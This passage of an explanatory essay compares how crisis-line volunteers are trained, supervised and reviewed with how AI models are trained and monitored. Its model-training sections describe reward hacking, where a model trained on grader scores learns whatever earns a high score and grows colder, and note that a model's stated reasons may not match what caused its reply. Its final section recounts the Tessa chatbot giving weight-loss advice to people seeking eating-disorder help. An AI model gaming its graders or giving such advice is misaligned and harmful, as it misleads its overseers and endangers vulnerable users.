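They call this point a downturn. In one paraphrased example, a texter says they have wanted to die for a week, and the counselor praises their openness and asks for their first name. In a similar conversation much later, the same counselor offers support and asks what happened recently to make the texter feel this way.

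Early changes in how a counselor handled such moments predicted whether they would eventually improve with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too inaccurate for deciding who needs extra supervision, and the researchers say their method is not ready for that use. The study also leaves out most counselors, because they quit before reaching 125 conversations.

### What the end of a call cannot show

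Nearly all of these studies measure how a caller seems or feels by the end of a single contact. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all reported less suicidal distress after calls. But the studies measured distress in very different ways, and a fall in distress during a call does not prove that the call caused the improvement. Distress Centre teaches its trainees that crises tend to resolve over time. People probably call when they feel worst, so some would feel better an hour later even if nobody answered.

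Studies that follow callers for longer lose many of them. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), researchers assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls but reached only 380 of them within the next three weeks. If, for example, 40% of those 380 had suicidal thoughts again, the rate among all 1,085 could be anywhere from 14% (if none of the others did) to 79% (if all of them did).

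Feeling better for an evening can matter a great deal to someone who might otherwise have attempted suicide that night. But neither the monitoring studies nor the training trials compared later suicide deaths, so they can't show whether better-trained responders save more lives.

### Practice with simulated callers

Several crisis lines now use AI models in place of the second person in training role-play. Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health* describes how the Trevor Project, a US crisis service for LGBTQ young people, developed two simulated callers with funding and staff from Google. Two former Trevor Project employees then founded ReflexAI, which sells similar simulations to 988 centers. Its chief executive says trainees who use them come to human-led role-play better prepared and more comfortable asking about suicide directly. However, he is describing his own product and gives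 no comparison with other training.

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, ran a randomized study of this kind of practice with 94 novices who had less than a year of counseling experience. Most were students or graduates in fields such as psychology and social work. Each novice chatted with a simulated client for 10 minutes, practiced with a second for 20 minutes and then chatted with a third for 10 minutes. During the practice, one group could also read another model's feedback on the strengths and faults of their replies, along with suggested alternatives.

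Classifiers then estimated how often the novices used each skill well or badly. The figures are percentage-point changes from the first chat to the last.

| Share of replies with | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Good reflections of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

The clearest result is the 15-point difference in empathy. The feedback group also improved significantly in reflections and questions, but not significantly more than the other group. The study is therefore good evidence that feedback kept empathy from falling, but weaker evidence that it taught the other skills.

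Louie and colleagues explain the fall convincingly. The simulated clients were skeptical of suggestions, so novices in both groups learned to make fewer bad ones. But the clients reacted much the same to warm and cold replies, so novices without feedback had little reason to stay warm. Those novices still became more confident in their listening skills.

The study had no group that went without practice, and none of its scenarios involved suicide. The final test used another simulated client, so we don't know how the novices would have treated a real one. The feedback model and the classifiers were also trained on the same expert-annotated conversations, so the feedback group may partly have learned empathy as those annotators defined it.

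Trainers who build simulations could focus on the moments when a reply matters most. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, looked for points in Crisis Text Line conversations where different plausible replies led to very different forecasts of whether the texter would leave. These points were more common when a texter was unsure how to go on, asked for advice or disclosed something significant. Counselors took about 7.5 seconds longer to answer then, which suggests they noticed the difficulty.

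### How a model learns a specification

AI developers have their own versions of most of these steps. The comparison below is an inference from how the two kinds of training work.

| Material | Volunteer | Model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Reads and discusses the rules | Trains on the text of the specification | Can state a rule without following it |
| Examples | Watches a trainer take a practice call | Trains to produce similar replies | Copies gaps in the example |
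| Graded practice | Takes practice calls and gets feedback | Writes replies that people or automated graders score | Learns whatever earns a good score |
| Real conversations | Takes calls beside a mentor | Trains on transcripts of counselors' work | Copies counselors' mistakes |

Developers can combine these methods, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. A model learns the text of safety rules and examples of reasoning about them, then practices on requests while a grader with access to the rules scores its replies. Because the grader is also a model, developers can run far more practice than any human trainer could. But any mistake in the rules, or in how the grader applies them, affects all of that practice.

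Empathy fell among the novices in Louie and colleagues' study, and the same could happen to a model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a simulated user accepts every reply equally well and the grader checks only for bad advice, kindness doesn't raise the score. The model might learn to give bad advice less often but become colder.

Human trainers can also ask trainees to explain their choices, and the Nightline Association wants trainees to have a right of reply for this purpose. A trainee who did not ask about suicide might have forgotten, or might have been afraid of putting the idea in the caller's head. Those mistakes need different corrections, but a grader that only checks whether the question was asked would score them the same. A developer can also ask a model for its reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be what caused the reply.

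### CARE and the Sahar chats

Sahar is an Israeli crisis chat service in Hebrew and Arabic that handles more than 50,000 chats a year. Its counselors are trained volunteers, and clinicians are on duty during each shift to monitor conversations and give guidance. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used its chats to train a model that suggests replies to these counselors. (Louie and colleagues' practice platform is also named CARE, but the two systems are separate.)

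The team selected 1,000 chats in each language and used 800 for training and 200 for testing. They split each training chat into many examples, each containing the conversation so far and the counselor's next message. They then trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to predict that message. The training penalized errors only on the counselor's words:

*Loss = −Σ log P(word | everything before it)*

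The sum covers only the words the counselor wrote, so the model learned to write like a counselor, with the caller's messages as context.

In the test, CARE's replies were closer to the counselors' actual replies than were the replies of three models without this training. The researchers also sorted replies by strategy: reflecting what the person said, prompting them to say more, making a suggestion, or none of these. CARE used the same strategy as the counselor in 53% of Hebrew replies and 74% of Arabic ones. In one example, an ordinary model recommends a mental health professional, while CARE acknowledges the person's disappointment and wish to move on.

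These results mostly show that a model trained on Sahar's counselors writes more like them. Whether that is good depends on the quality of the chats, which the counselors rated themselves. The researchers used only chats rated 4 or 5 out of 5. In Arabic, the 1,000 selected chats were 42% of the whole collection, so the selection cannot have been very strict. In Louie and colleagues' study, the least skilled novices overestimated themselves the most. Sahar's counselors have more training and may judge themselves more accurately, but their ratings don't include the view of the person who needed help.

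Omissions are a bigger problem. If a counselor has a warm conversation, never asks about suicide and gives the chat a 5, the training treats every message in it as correct. CARE would also score lower on similarity if it asked about suicide at a point in a test chat where the counselor had not. Astrin and colleagues do not report how often Sahar's counselors left this question out. In the US calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored, responders left it out about half the time.

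A counselor reviews CARE's suggestions before anything reaches the caller, which should catch many bad replies. But counselors can spot something wrong in a suggested message more easily than they can notice a missing question, especially when handling several chats at once. The researchers acknowledge that similar wording does not prove clinical effectiveness and call for ratings by practicing counselors.

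### Whose conversations are they?

Astrin and colleagues used automated tools to remove personal details from the chats. They do not say whether the people who had written to Sahar agreed to have their chats used to train a model. Removing names makes people harder to identify, but it does not replace asking for their consent.

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, had given Loris, a for-profit company it had spun off and partly owned, data from its conversations with people in crisis. Loris used the data to make customer service software. Crisis Text Line pointed out that the data was anonymized and that its terms of service had disclosed the sharing. Critics replied that people in a crisis could hardly give meaningful consent through a link to a long legal document. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

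The critics had the better argument. Someone who needs help immediately can't easily read or negotiate terms, and may think that refusing them means going without help. Texters also would not have expected this use of their conversations. A person might gladly let a crisis line learn from their conversation to help the next caller, yet object to a company using it to improve customer service.

The later work by Nguyen and colleagues, which an ethics board approved, used conversations from the same service for a purpose much closer to the service's own. They kept the redacted data on secure servers and gave none of it to outside models. Janssen and colleagues did not ask visitors for informed consent either, because they considered their work an evaluation of the service. CARE is a harder case because, although it is meant to help Sahar's own counselors, a trained model can be copied and reused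 in ways that an evaluation cannot.

A crisis line could ask for permission to use a conversation after it ends, once the person is calmer, and make clear that refusing has no effect on future help. The request should mention model training specifically. Many people would not answer, and those who did would probably be people whose conversations had gone well, so the model would learn less about difficult contacts. Role-plays between consenting volunteers could provide some of the missing examples. They are less realistic, but trainers can include the situations that responders handle worst and correct the replies before a model learns from them.

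### Testing the training as well as the rule

The Lifeline's experience after 2007 suggests that developers should check whether a new rule changes a model's behavior as intended. Suppose a developer adds a rule that the model must ask about suicide at the first sign of serious distress. The developer could measure how often the model asks in realistic conversations before and after training. Some of the test conversations should contain only indirect signs, because a model can learn to ask when someone mentions death and still miss a user who says that everyone would be better off without them.

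The training method needs its own comparison. A developer could train one copy of the model on examples alone and another on examples plus graded practice, then test both with users and scenarios absent from their training. Experienced crisis counselors should judge at least a sample of the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If the same grader trains and tests the model, a high score may only mean that the model has learned that grader's preferences.

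Simulated users also need checking before a model practices with them. They should open up after a good reply and withdraw after a cold one, as real callers often do, and some should deny suicidal thoughts at first. The test also has to cover behavior that the new rule does not mention. If Louie and colleagues had counted only poor suggestions, their practice-only group would have looked like a success, even though its empathy had fallen.

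## Live supervision and call review

Even well-trained responders leave things out, so crisis lines also supervise them at work. "Supervision" can mean four activities: helping a responder during a contact, approving a serious step before it happens, supporting the responder emotionally afterward, and scoring contacts against a standard. A service can do one of these well and neglect another. For example, a volunteer might have a mentor who supports them after every hard call, but never learn that they keep forgetting to ask about suicide because nobody scores their calls.

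Services also use the word "supervision" differently. The Nightline Association's *Support and Supervision Policy* (2025), another of its templates for student Nightlines, uses "support" for the debriefing right after a call or shift, and "supervision" for monitoring the service over time and checking how calls continue to affect volunteers. At a 988 center, a supervisor is mainly someone a counselor can consult about a difficult decision.

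### Help during a contact

The 988 Lifeline requires centers to have a supervisor available whenever they are open, so that a counselor who is unsure how to help a caller at imminent risk can quickly get a second opinion. Each center must specify how counselors reach the supervisor and when they have to.

988 Lifeline defines a supervisor as someone who regularly manages or trains staff and knows the center's current policies on imminent risk. A shift supervisor or training coordinator would count, but experience alone does not qualify a colleague. Counselors can still consult a peer, but the center can't count that as supervision, probably because colleagues with the same training may share the same blind spots and neither has the authority to settle the matter.

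Centerstone, a mental health organization whose 988 staff work remotely, has several levels of supervision available at all times, including employees who focus solely on clinical supervision, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Inside Centerstone's strategy to manage high-acuity 988 calls*. Other centers may find this harder to provide. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, counselors consult a supervisor, "if available", when judging imminent risk. CrisisCrowd, reporting on a 2023 survey of crisis counselors, recommended easing a shortage of supervisors by inviting experienced counselors to supervise part time. These counselors would fit the 988 definition if supervising became a regular part of their work.

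Samaritans and the Nightlines rely more on peers. A Samaritans volunteer is never alone on a shift and can talk things through with a shift leader, as one volunteer explains on the Samaritans website. During a frightening call, a more experienced colleague may suggest what to say.

The Nightline template requires at least two volunteers on duty, one of whom must always be free to help. With only two on duty, the Nightline can therefore take just one call at a time. New volunteers work alongside an experienced one until they have completed three full shifts. During a suicide call, volunteers can also contact a support mentor or the welfare officer.

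A Nightline volunteer who happens to be free would not count as a supervisor at a 988 center. But Nightline volunteers mostly listen, so they make fewer decisions that need a supervisor's authority than 988 responders, who may have to send the police.

All of these arrangements work best when responders realize they need help, because a responder who is confident in a wrong judgment sees no reason to consult anyone.

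### Approval before a serious step

A counselor who asks a supervisor for advice still makes the decision, unlike one who needs approval. The 988 Lifeline recommends, but does not require, that a supervisor approve any request for emergency services.

The danger of waiting may explain this. When an attempt is in progress, a few minutes spent finding a supervisor could be fatal. If the caller is at imminent risk but has not acted, there is usually more time, and the supervisor may think of an alternative that the counselor has missed. A center could therefore require a supervisor's approval unless an attempt is in progress, in which case the counselor would only have to notify the supervisor promptly.

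A supervisor must review every request for emergency services afterward, even if the caller agreed to the dispatch. The review should ideally take place within 72 hours, with the counselor present if possible. The supervisor uses a form to check whether the counselor built rapport, completed a thorough safety assessment, tried to calm the situation, sought consent and exhausted the other options. The supervisor also notes whether the counselor needs more training.

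988 Lifeline wants centers to be accountable when "an individual's right to choose is taken away". It also wants staff to be able to discuss that decision in a supportive setting once the stress has passed. These aims can conflict, because a counselor who expects blame may be less candid about what went wrong.

The reviews also miss some errors, because only a dispatch triggers a review. A supervisor can discover that a counselor sent the police too readily, but not that a counselor failed to send help to someone who needed it. To find these failures, a center has to examine calls that ended without a dispatch. Such failures were common on US crisis lines in the early 2000s.

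### Support after a shift

Under the Nightline Association's template, a volunteer who has taken a suicide call must end their shift. They may stay in the office for company but cannot take more calls. A member of the support team offers a debrief, preferably straight away or the next morning, and checks in again a week later. After other shifts, a mentor emails the volunteer the next day to ask how the shift went.

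Volunteers may tell a shift partner how they feel, but to protect confidentiality, they may share details about the call or caller only with the support mentor. Some volunteers avoid asking for help at all. The association says likely reasons include pride, fear of burdening others, and guilt about discussing a caller who was worried about confidentiality. A mentor can get around some of these barriers by starting the conversation.

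Much of the support at Samaritans is informal. In Samaritans' *Doug's story*, a volunteer explains that he and his shift partner sometimes take the next waiting call and sometimes stop to debrief. Volunteers also vent to one another about callers who were abusive or seemed to be wasting their time. Many try hard to keep an open mind during a call and let themselves judge the caller only afterward. Venting relieves frustration and brings volunteers closer, but it may make them more suspicious of the next caller.

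Looking after volunteers probably improves the service, because someone still upset by the last call will find it harder to listen to the next one. But it is a poor way to find mistakes, because the mentor usually knows only what the volunteer reports, and volunteers can't report an omission they didn't notice.

### Listening in

Samaritans introduced routine call monitoring in 2021 after discovering serious misconduct. The Independent's *Samaritans to 'listen in' on conversations* reported that the charity had identified 44 serious safeguarding incidents since 2017, and that some male volunteers had met women for sex after speaking with them on the phone. Samaritans said that listening in would help prevent inappropriate relationships.

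Yeovil Samaritans, a branch in southwest England, describes three kinds of listening in. New volunteers first listen to an experienced colleague, who later listens to them. Every volunteer then has a mentored shift once a year. Volunteers at a central Quality hub also listen to random calls and flag poor or exceptional service. They may record how the volunteer performed, but they keep no additional information about what was said.

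Samaritans never records phone calls, so anyone reviewing one has to listen live. But it keeps chats and emails for 30 days after a person's last contact, so reviewers can read them later.

Random listening is unlikely to catch rare misconduct. Samaritans took about 13 million calls during the period of the 44 incidents, or roughly one incident per 300,000 calls. If each incident began with a single call and reviewers had heard 3% of all calls, they would have expected to hear only one or two of the 44. Monitoring might still deter misconduct, because volunteers do not know when someone is listening. Random listening is much better at finding common faults, such as failing to ask about suicide.

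988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires centers themselves to accept routine monitoring against standards set by the network's administrator, so a center can't rely entirely on its own idea of a good call.

### How reviewers score a call

Reviewers usually hear a small sample. According to Lines for Life's *Leading the Way with AI Use for Crisis Response and Suicide Prevention*, most US call centers check about 3% of their calls each month. For a counselor who takes 100 calls a month, that is three calls. Suppose the counselor forgets to ask about suicide in one call out of ten. The chance that a random sample of three includes at least one of those calls is:

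*1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%*

In almost three out of four months, the reviewer would hear no omission. A center can still pool the samples to learn how its counselors perform as a group, but it needs many months of calls to judge one counselor fairly.

The reviewer also needs a rating form. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues at the research organization RAND designed one for monitoring live calls at ten California crisis centers. They wanted raters to score quickly and consistently, and they built on earlier work so that the results might be comparable with national studies. Raters have to be quick because they can't rewind a live call. The need for speed and consistency favors simple items, such as whether the counselor asked about suicide, over harder ones, such as how well the counselor understood the caller.

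To check consistency, two people rate the same calls. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because raters who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of calls, they would agree on about 82% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement.

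Ratings improve calls only if someone acts on them. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* found that monitoring and feedback were important in getting staff to help callers plan for safety. It also found that crisis services need to refine their definition of "quality" and identify appropriate ways to measure it.

### When a metric does not fit the caller

Another Missouri study shows why the choice of measure matters. Theresa Anasti and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis interviewed 21 frontline counselors and seven managers about their work after 988 launched with new performance metrics. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) reports that counselors sometimes stretched the recommended call limits or adapted safety plans when the standard measures did not fit a caller's needs.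 Anasti said they "weren't necessarily 'breaking rules,'" but were using their expertise to meet those needs.

The researchers also found that transparent management helped keep morale high when the metrics were introduced. Counselors probably accept a target more easily if they know why it exists and can explain why they missed it.

These findings come from interviews in one state, and people tend to describe their own departures from a rule as good judgment. The interviews can't show whether callers were better off, and a longer call may help one person while another waits in the queue. Counselors do not necessarily object to time limits. CrisisCrowd recommended standardizing them nationally and including counselors in the discussion, partly so that callers would have enough time for safety planning.

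A supervisor who sees that a call ran far over the time limit should find out why before marking the call down. If counselors keep exceeding the limit for good reasons, the center should change it.

### Machine scoring of calls

Lines for Life, which answers 988 calls in Oregon, used to review about 3% of its calls. It then trained AI to evaluate calls and planned to cover every 988 call by the end of 2024. Lines for Life's *The Human Touch* later reported that AI was evaluating every call. The criteria include how deeply the counselor empathizes and whether they ask open-ended questions, and the organization uses the results to coach individual counselors. Its clinical chief said that AI would never deal with callers directly.

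The first announcement mainly shows that complete review is practical. It gives no figures on how often the AI agrees with human reviewers or whether callers benefit.

Centerstone audits calls with a Zoom product that also measures how long the counselor takes to ask the first risk question and how much of the time each person speaks. Both measures are objective, but neither has an obviously ideal value. A counselor may ask about suicide quickly because they are attentive or because they are rushing, and a caller who is crying may say very little.

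The best evidence for machine scoring comes from a peer-reviewed study of a narrower task, detecting suicide risk assessment in crisis calls. Imel, Pace and Pruett (2024) used 476 calls in which people had labeled 193,257 statements. The model's labels were highly consistent with those of human raters, though it performed worse on some rare labels.

Rare labels are hard for a model to learn because it has few examples. If counselors ask a certain question in 1% of calls, 476 calls contain about five examples. Yet a rare exchange can be the most important part of a call, such as when the counselor learns that an attempt is in progress.

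Imel and colleagues tested whether a risk assessment took place, which is easier to establish than whether the counselor did it well. Their result supports using software to find calls in which nobody asked about suicide. It gives much less support to using software to score depth of empathy, which would need a separate comparison with human raters.

### The AI counterparts

Developers have tools that resemble three of the four kinds of supervision. The comparison is an inference from how these tools work.

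| Kind of supervision | On a crisis line | Around an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help during a contact | A counselor consults a supervisor | A classifier detects risk and the system routes the user to another model | The second model takes over instead of advising |
| Approval | A supervisor approves a dispatch | A person confirms an action before the model takes it | The person is often the user |
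| Emotional support | A mentor debriefs the volunteer | No close counterpart for the model | Human reviewers may still need it |
| Scoring | A reviewer rates a sample of calls | Automated graders and clinicians rate replies | Graders can cover far more conversations |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A classifier can trigger the switch even if the first model has not noticed anything wrong, which helps with the problem of the confident counselor who never asks for help.

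By the 988 standard, the second model may still be closer to a peer than a supervisor, because it comes from the same developer and may have learned the same mistakes. It would be more like a supervisor if the developer had tested it specifically on crises and given it options the first model lacked, such as bringing in a human.

Classifiers also raise many false alarms when what they detect is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other messages. Per million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and about 5,000 incorrectly, so about 8% of its flags would be right. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false positives to catch more of the dangerous conversations.

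A system with that many false alarms should respond to a flag in a way that does little harm if the flag is wrong. Moving the user to a more careful model meets that test, but telling a relative or the police does not. A person needs to review the flag before either of them is told, as OpenAI's reviewers do before they alert a trusted contact.

AI agents that can send emails or spend money often need approval from the user rather than a supervisor. This protects the user from the model's mistakes but offers little protection from decisions the user makes in distress. Someone who tells an agent to give away their savings during a crisis will probably also click "confirm". An independent reviewer would be closer to a 988 supervisor but could not check every email. The supervisor's approval is a useful check partly because dispatches are uncommon enough for the supervisor to consider each one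 carefully.

Supervisors don't need to send a model home after a difficult conversation. The nearest equivalent of a tired responder is a model whose replies get worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI tested for this with long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. The people who review flagged conversations, however, read distressing messages much as crisis-line volunteers do, often without being able to reply, so the Nightline rules on breaks and debriefing could suit them well.

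### Clinicians' ratings of AI replies

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, comparing a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. It also used automated graders to score replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Responses in clinicians' comparison | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated compliance score, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
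|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Automated tests and clinicians' assessments both showed improvement, but they differed on where it was largest. In the automated tests, failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. Clinicians saw the most improvement in suicide and self-harm, where the automated tests showed the least. The two methods used different older models for comparison, which could explain the difference, but the automated scores still can't simply replace clinical opinion.

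The clinicians did not always agree with one another either. Their agreement on whether a reply was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%, which OpenAI calls fair. OpenAI's announcement does not give kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and here depends on how many replies the clinicians judged undesirable. If they judged half of them undesirable, kappa would be between about 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged one in five undesirable, it would be between about 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor.

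A compliance score of 91% means that an automated grader found 91% of replies in line with the detailed guides OpenAI wrote for such conversations. It can't mean that clinicians would approve of 91% of them, because experts disagree about roughly a quarter of replies. Clinicians in the same network also wrote ideal responses for the company, so the ratings and the standard may share some assumptions.

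Some of the disagreement between raters may be about values. One clinician may want the model to recommend professional help at once, while another may want it to let the user talk first. Averaging their scores would hide this disagreement, which the developer has to resolve in its behavior specification. Raters can instead discuss the replies they scored differently, and the developer can then record which approach it chose and why.

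Automated graders need a similar comparison with people. Bentley, Belli and colleagues did a human validation study of VERA-MH, Spring Health's chatbot test, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They work for Spring Health, so a comparison by outside researchers would also be valuable.

### Reviewing every conversation

Reviewing every call can catch problems that a 3% sample can miss. If a counselor forgets to ask about suicide in one call out of ten, a month's results would include about ten such calls, and a coach could help straight away. Complete review is also fairer, since a counselor's rating no longer depends on which three calls a reviewer happened to hear.

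More coverage reduces random error but does nothing about a mistake in the standard. Suppose a center wants to know the share of calls, *p*, in which counselors fail to ask about suicide. If it reviews *n* random calls, the expected squared error of its estimate is approximately:

*bias² + p(1 − p)/n*

In an invented example, counselors fail to ask about suicide in 20% of calls. Careful human reviewers who check 300 calls will typically be off by about 2.3 percentage points. Software checks all 10,000 calls but wrongly counts "Are you safe tonight?" as a question about suicide. Counselors ask only that in 8% of calls, so the software reports a failure rate of 12%, which is 8 points too low. Scoring another 10,000 calls would not reduce this error.

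A wrong standard also affects more people when software applies it. The software would wrongly pass 800 calls, while human reviewers who made the same mistake in a 3% sample would wrongly pass about 24. Counselors across the center would then learn that the vague question was good enough.

A standard can also penalize good work. If a Missouri counselor stays on the line past the limit for a good reason, a human reviewer might come across the call and ask about it. Software that scores every call against the limit would mark the counselor down each time. The counselor might start ending calls on time, which would improve the center's figures but leave some callers with less help.

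Counselors can also learn to aim for a high score. If the software rewards open-ended questions, they may ask more of them than a conversation needs. Some Samaritans callers have complained that volunteers sounded scripted or robotic, and constant scoring could make that worse. An AI model trained on a grader's scores runs the same risk.

Reviewing every call also has a drawback for callers. Samaritans can listen to a few live calls without recording anything, but software has to process every conversation. A caller who worries about who might be listening could reasonably see that as a different service.

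Reviewing every call is better for checking simple facts that software can detect reliably, such as whether anyone asked about suicide. A center may learn more about empathy or the right length of a call by reading a few conversations carefully. A service can do both by having software screen every call and people review the calls it flags, along with a random sample of the rest.

That last group is easy to neglect, but without it nobody would learn what the software misses. It has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 200 randomly chosen calls that the software passed and find no mistakes, the true error rate among passed calls could still be as high as about 1.5%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n* when no errors turn up in *n* cases.

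If the reviewers find a mistake in the standard, a center that has kept its transcripts can correct the software and rescore the old calls far faster than human reviewers could. The center would still have to tell the counselors that some of their earlier feedback was wrong.

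## What happens after a mistake

Suppose a counselor ends a call without sending help, and the caller attempts suicide an hour later. The counselor may have asked all the right questions, heard convincing answers and made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. Perhaps they had never learned to check whether a caller has already taken steps to end their life. They may have disliked the caller and hung up. Or they may have followed the center's instruction to end every call after 20 minutes.

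Each explanation calls for a different response.

| Kind of error | How to recognize it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment in good faith | The counselor took the right steps but misread a difficult case | Supportive review |
| Skill gap | The counselor left out or mishandled a step that trained colleagues manage | Retraining, with practice |
| Misconduct | The counselor knowingly put the caller at risk or exploited them | Removal |
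| Bad policy | A well-trained colleague following the same rules would have done the same | A changed rule |

Supervisors usually look at one counselor at a time, so they can easily mistake a bad policy for a personal failing. On about half of the US calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored, responders did not ask about suicide, and the network had no common standard that required them to. Retraining those responders one by one would not have created one.

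Befrienders Worldwide reserves dismissal for deliberate acts. Its centers investigate every complaint, and they dismiss volunteers who deliberately endanger a caller's emotional or physical safety or deliberately harm the organization's reputation. A center could misuse the reputation rule against a volunteer who exposes a bad policy, and so lose one of the few ways of finding out about such policies.

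### The 988 review form

988 Lifeline provides a form for its 72-hour reviews of emergency dispatches. The supervisor checks whether the caller was at imminent risk or making a life-threatening attempt, and whether the written record matches what staff told one another while deciding. The form also covers the counselor's rapport with the caller and efforts to get consent, and whether the counselor found out what the caller was willing and able to do, attempted a safety plan and took account of the caller's wishes.

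According to the guide, everyone involved in the decision should take part in the review, along with a supervisor. In 2022, 988 Lifeline required the review to include both the counselor and the supervisor involved in the request, but under its 2024 policy it asks centers to include the counselor "when possible". That probably helps centers with part-time staff meet the deadline, but it weakens the review. A supervisor working only from the record can see that the counselor didn't suggest calling a friend, but not whether the counselor forgot or had a good reason to think the friend was dangerous.

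988 Lifeline wants these reviews to support staff, hold them accountable, and improve both policy and practice. The form is poorly suited to improving policy, since nearly every item concerns what the counselor did. If the supervisor can't tick "exhausted all other intervention options", the counselor may have forgotten the mobile crisis team, or may have been too rushed to call it. Mad in America, an outlet critical of mainstream psychiatry, quotes an account of how a long queue can push counselors to call 911 sooner so they can answer the next person. More training would not shorten the queue. A center could ask on the form whether another trained counselor would have done the same that night, and why.

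Centers that review only the calls that led to a dispatch can miss emergencies where no one was sent. To catch these, they could also review a call after a complaint, when someone calls back following a suicide attempt, or when a counselor feels uneasy about how a conversation ended.

### Why volunteers rarely learn how a caller fared

Most volunteers never find out whether they misjudged someone. The caller may be anonymous, and if the caller phones again, another volunteer will probably answer. A hospital that treats the caller usually has no way of knowing which volunteer the caller spoke to.

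Follow-up contacts fill part of this gap. 988 Lifeline (2025) requires centers to follow up with people who report suicidal thoughts during the contact or in the 24 hours before it. The network had recommended follow-up since 2012 and made it mandatory in February 2023. Behavioral Health Link's *988's Vital Missing Piece* reports that 91% of centers in a 2015 survey already provided it, most without dedicated funding. It also reports that no public state or federal dashboard shows how much follow-up takes place.

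Requiring centers to follow up with callers who report suicidal thoughts does little to reveal missed emergencies. If a counselor doesn't ask about suicide, the caller may never mention suicidal thoughts, and the center then has no duty to contact them again. The counselor who failed to ask most needs to learn what happened, but is among the least likely to find out.

Without this feedback, a volunteer can repeat a mistake for years and grow more confident, because every call seems to end well. Yet telling volunteers about every outcome would not solve the problem, since bad outcomes are rare and depend partly on luck. In an invented example, two volunteers each speak to 200 suicidal callers a year. The chance that a caller attempts suicide within a week is 0.5% after talking to the careful volunteer and 1% after talking to the careless one. Their chances of having at least one such caller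 in a year are:

*careful: 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

*careless: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%*

Most of the careful volunteers would hear of an attempt and might blame themselves, while about one in eight careless volunteers would hear of none. A large service could still detect the difference between careful and careless volunteers by pooling the outcomes of thousands of calls. Outcome data is therefore mainly useful for judging a service's rules and training. An individual volunteer learns more from a review of what they said and asked.

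### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Tessa came to give this advice. Researchers had built and tested Tessa as a rule-based program that could only choose from prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company operating it, added a feature that could generate new ones.

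On March 31, 2023, NEDA's chief executive told its helpline volunteers that NEDA was closing the line after more than 20 years and would expand its use of Tessa, a chatbot. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and when she asked for more detail, it soon gave her diet tips. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after she sent screenshots.

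NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's claims and later deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, Tessa. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's conversation, which began with the kind of question Tessa was meant to answer.

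NEDA and Cass still disagreed about who was responsible. Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract included the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive replied that Cass never told the organization about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

There had also been earlier warnings. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks. The wording was quickly removed. Cass's founder said it was part of the prewritten script, but a psychologist who had helped lead the original team denied that her team wrote it. The founder also described a second incident in early 2023, involving the generated answers, but NEDA's chief executive said she couldn't identify it.

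Whichever side is right about the contract, this was an institutional error. The public was using a different system from the one the researchers had tested. The two organizations responded to the early complaints by correcting particular sentences, but the complaints were also evidence that neither organization controlled what Tessa could say. An eating disorder specialist who read the upgraded chatbot's answers to a few hundred ordinary questions might well have found the problem before Maxwell did.

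Taking Tessa offline stopped the harm but didn't help the people who had already received the advice. According to Gizmodo, Maxwell pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received it. NEDA had also decided to close the helpline, so people who would have called it had neither a volunteer nor a chatbot to turn to.

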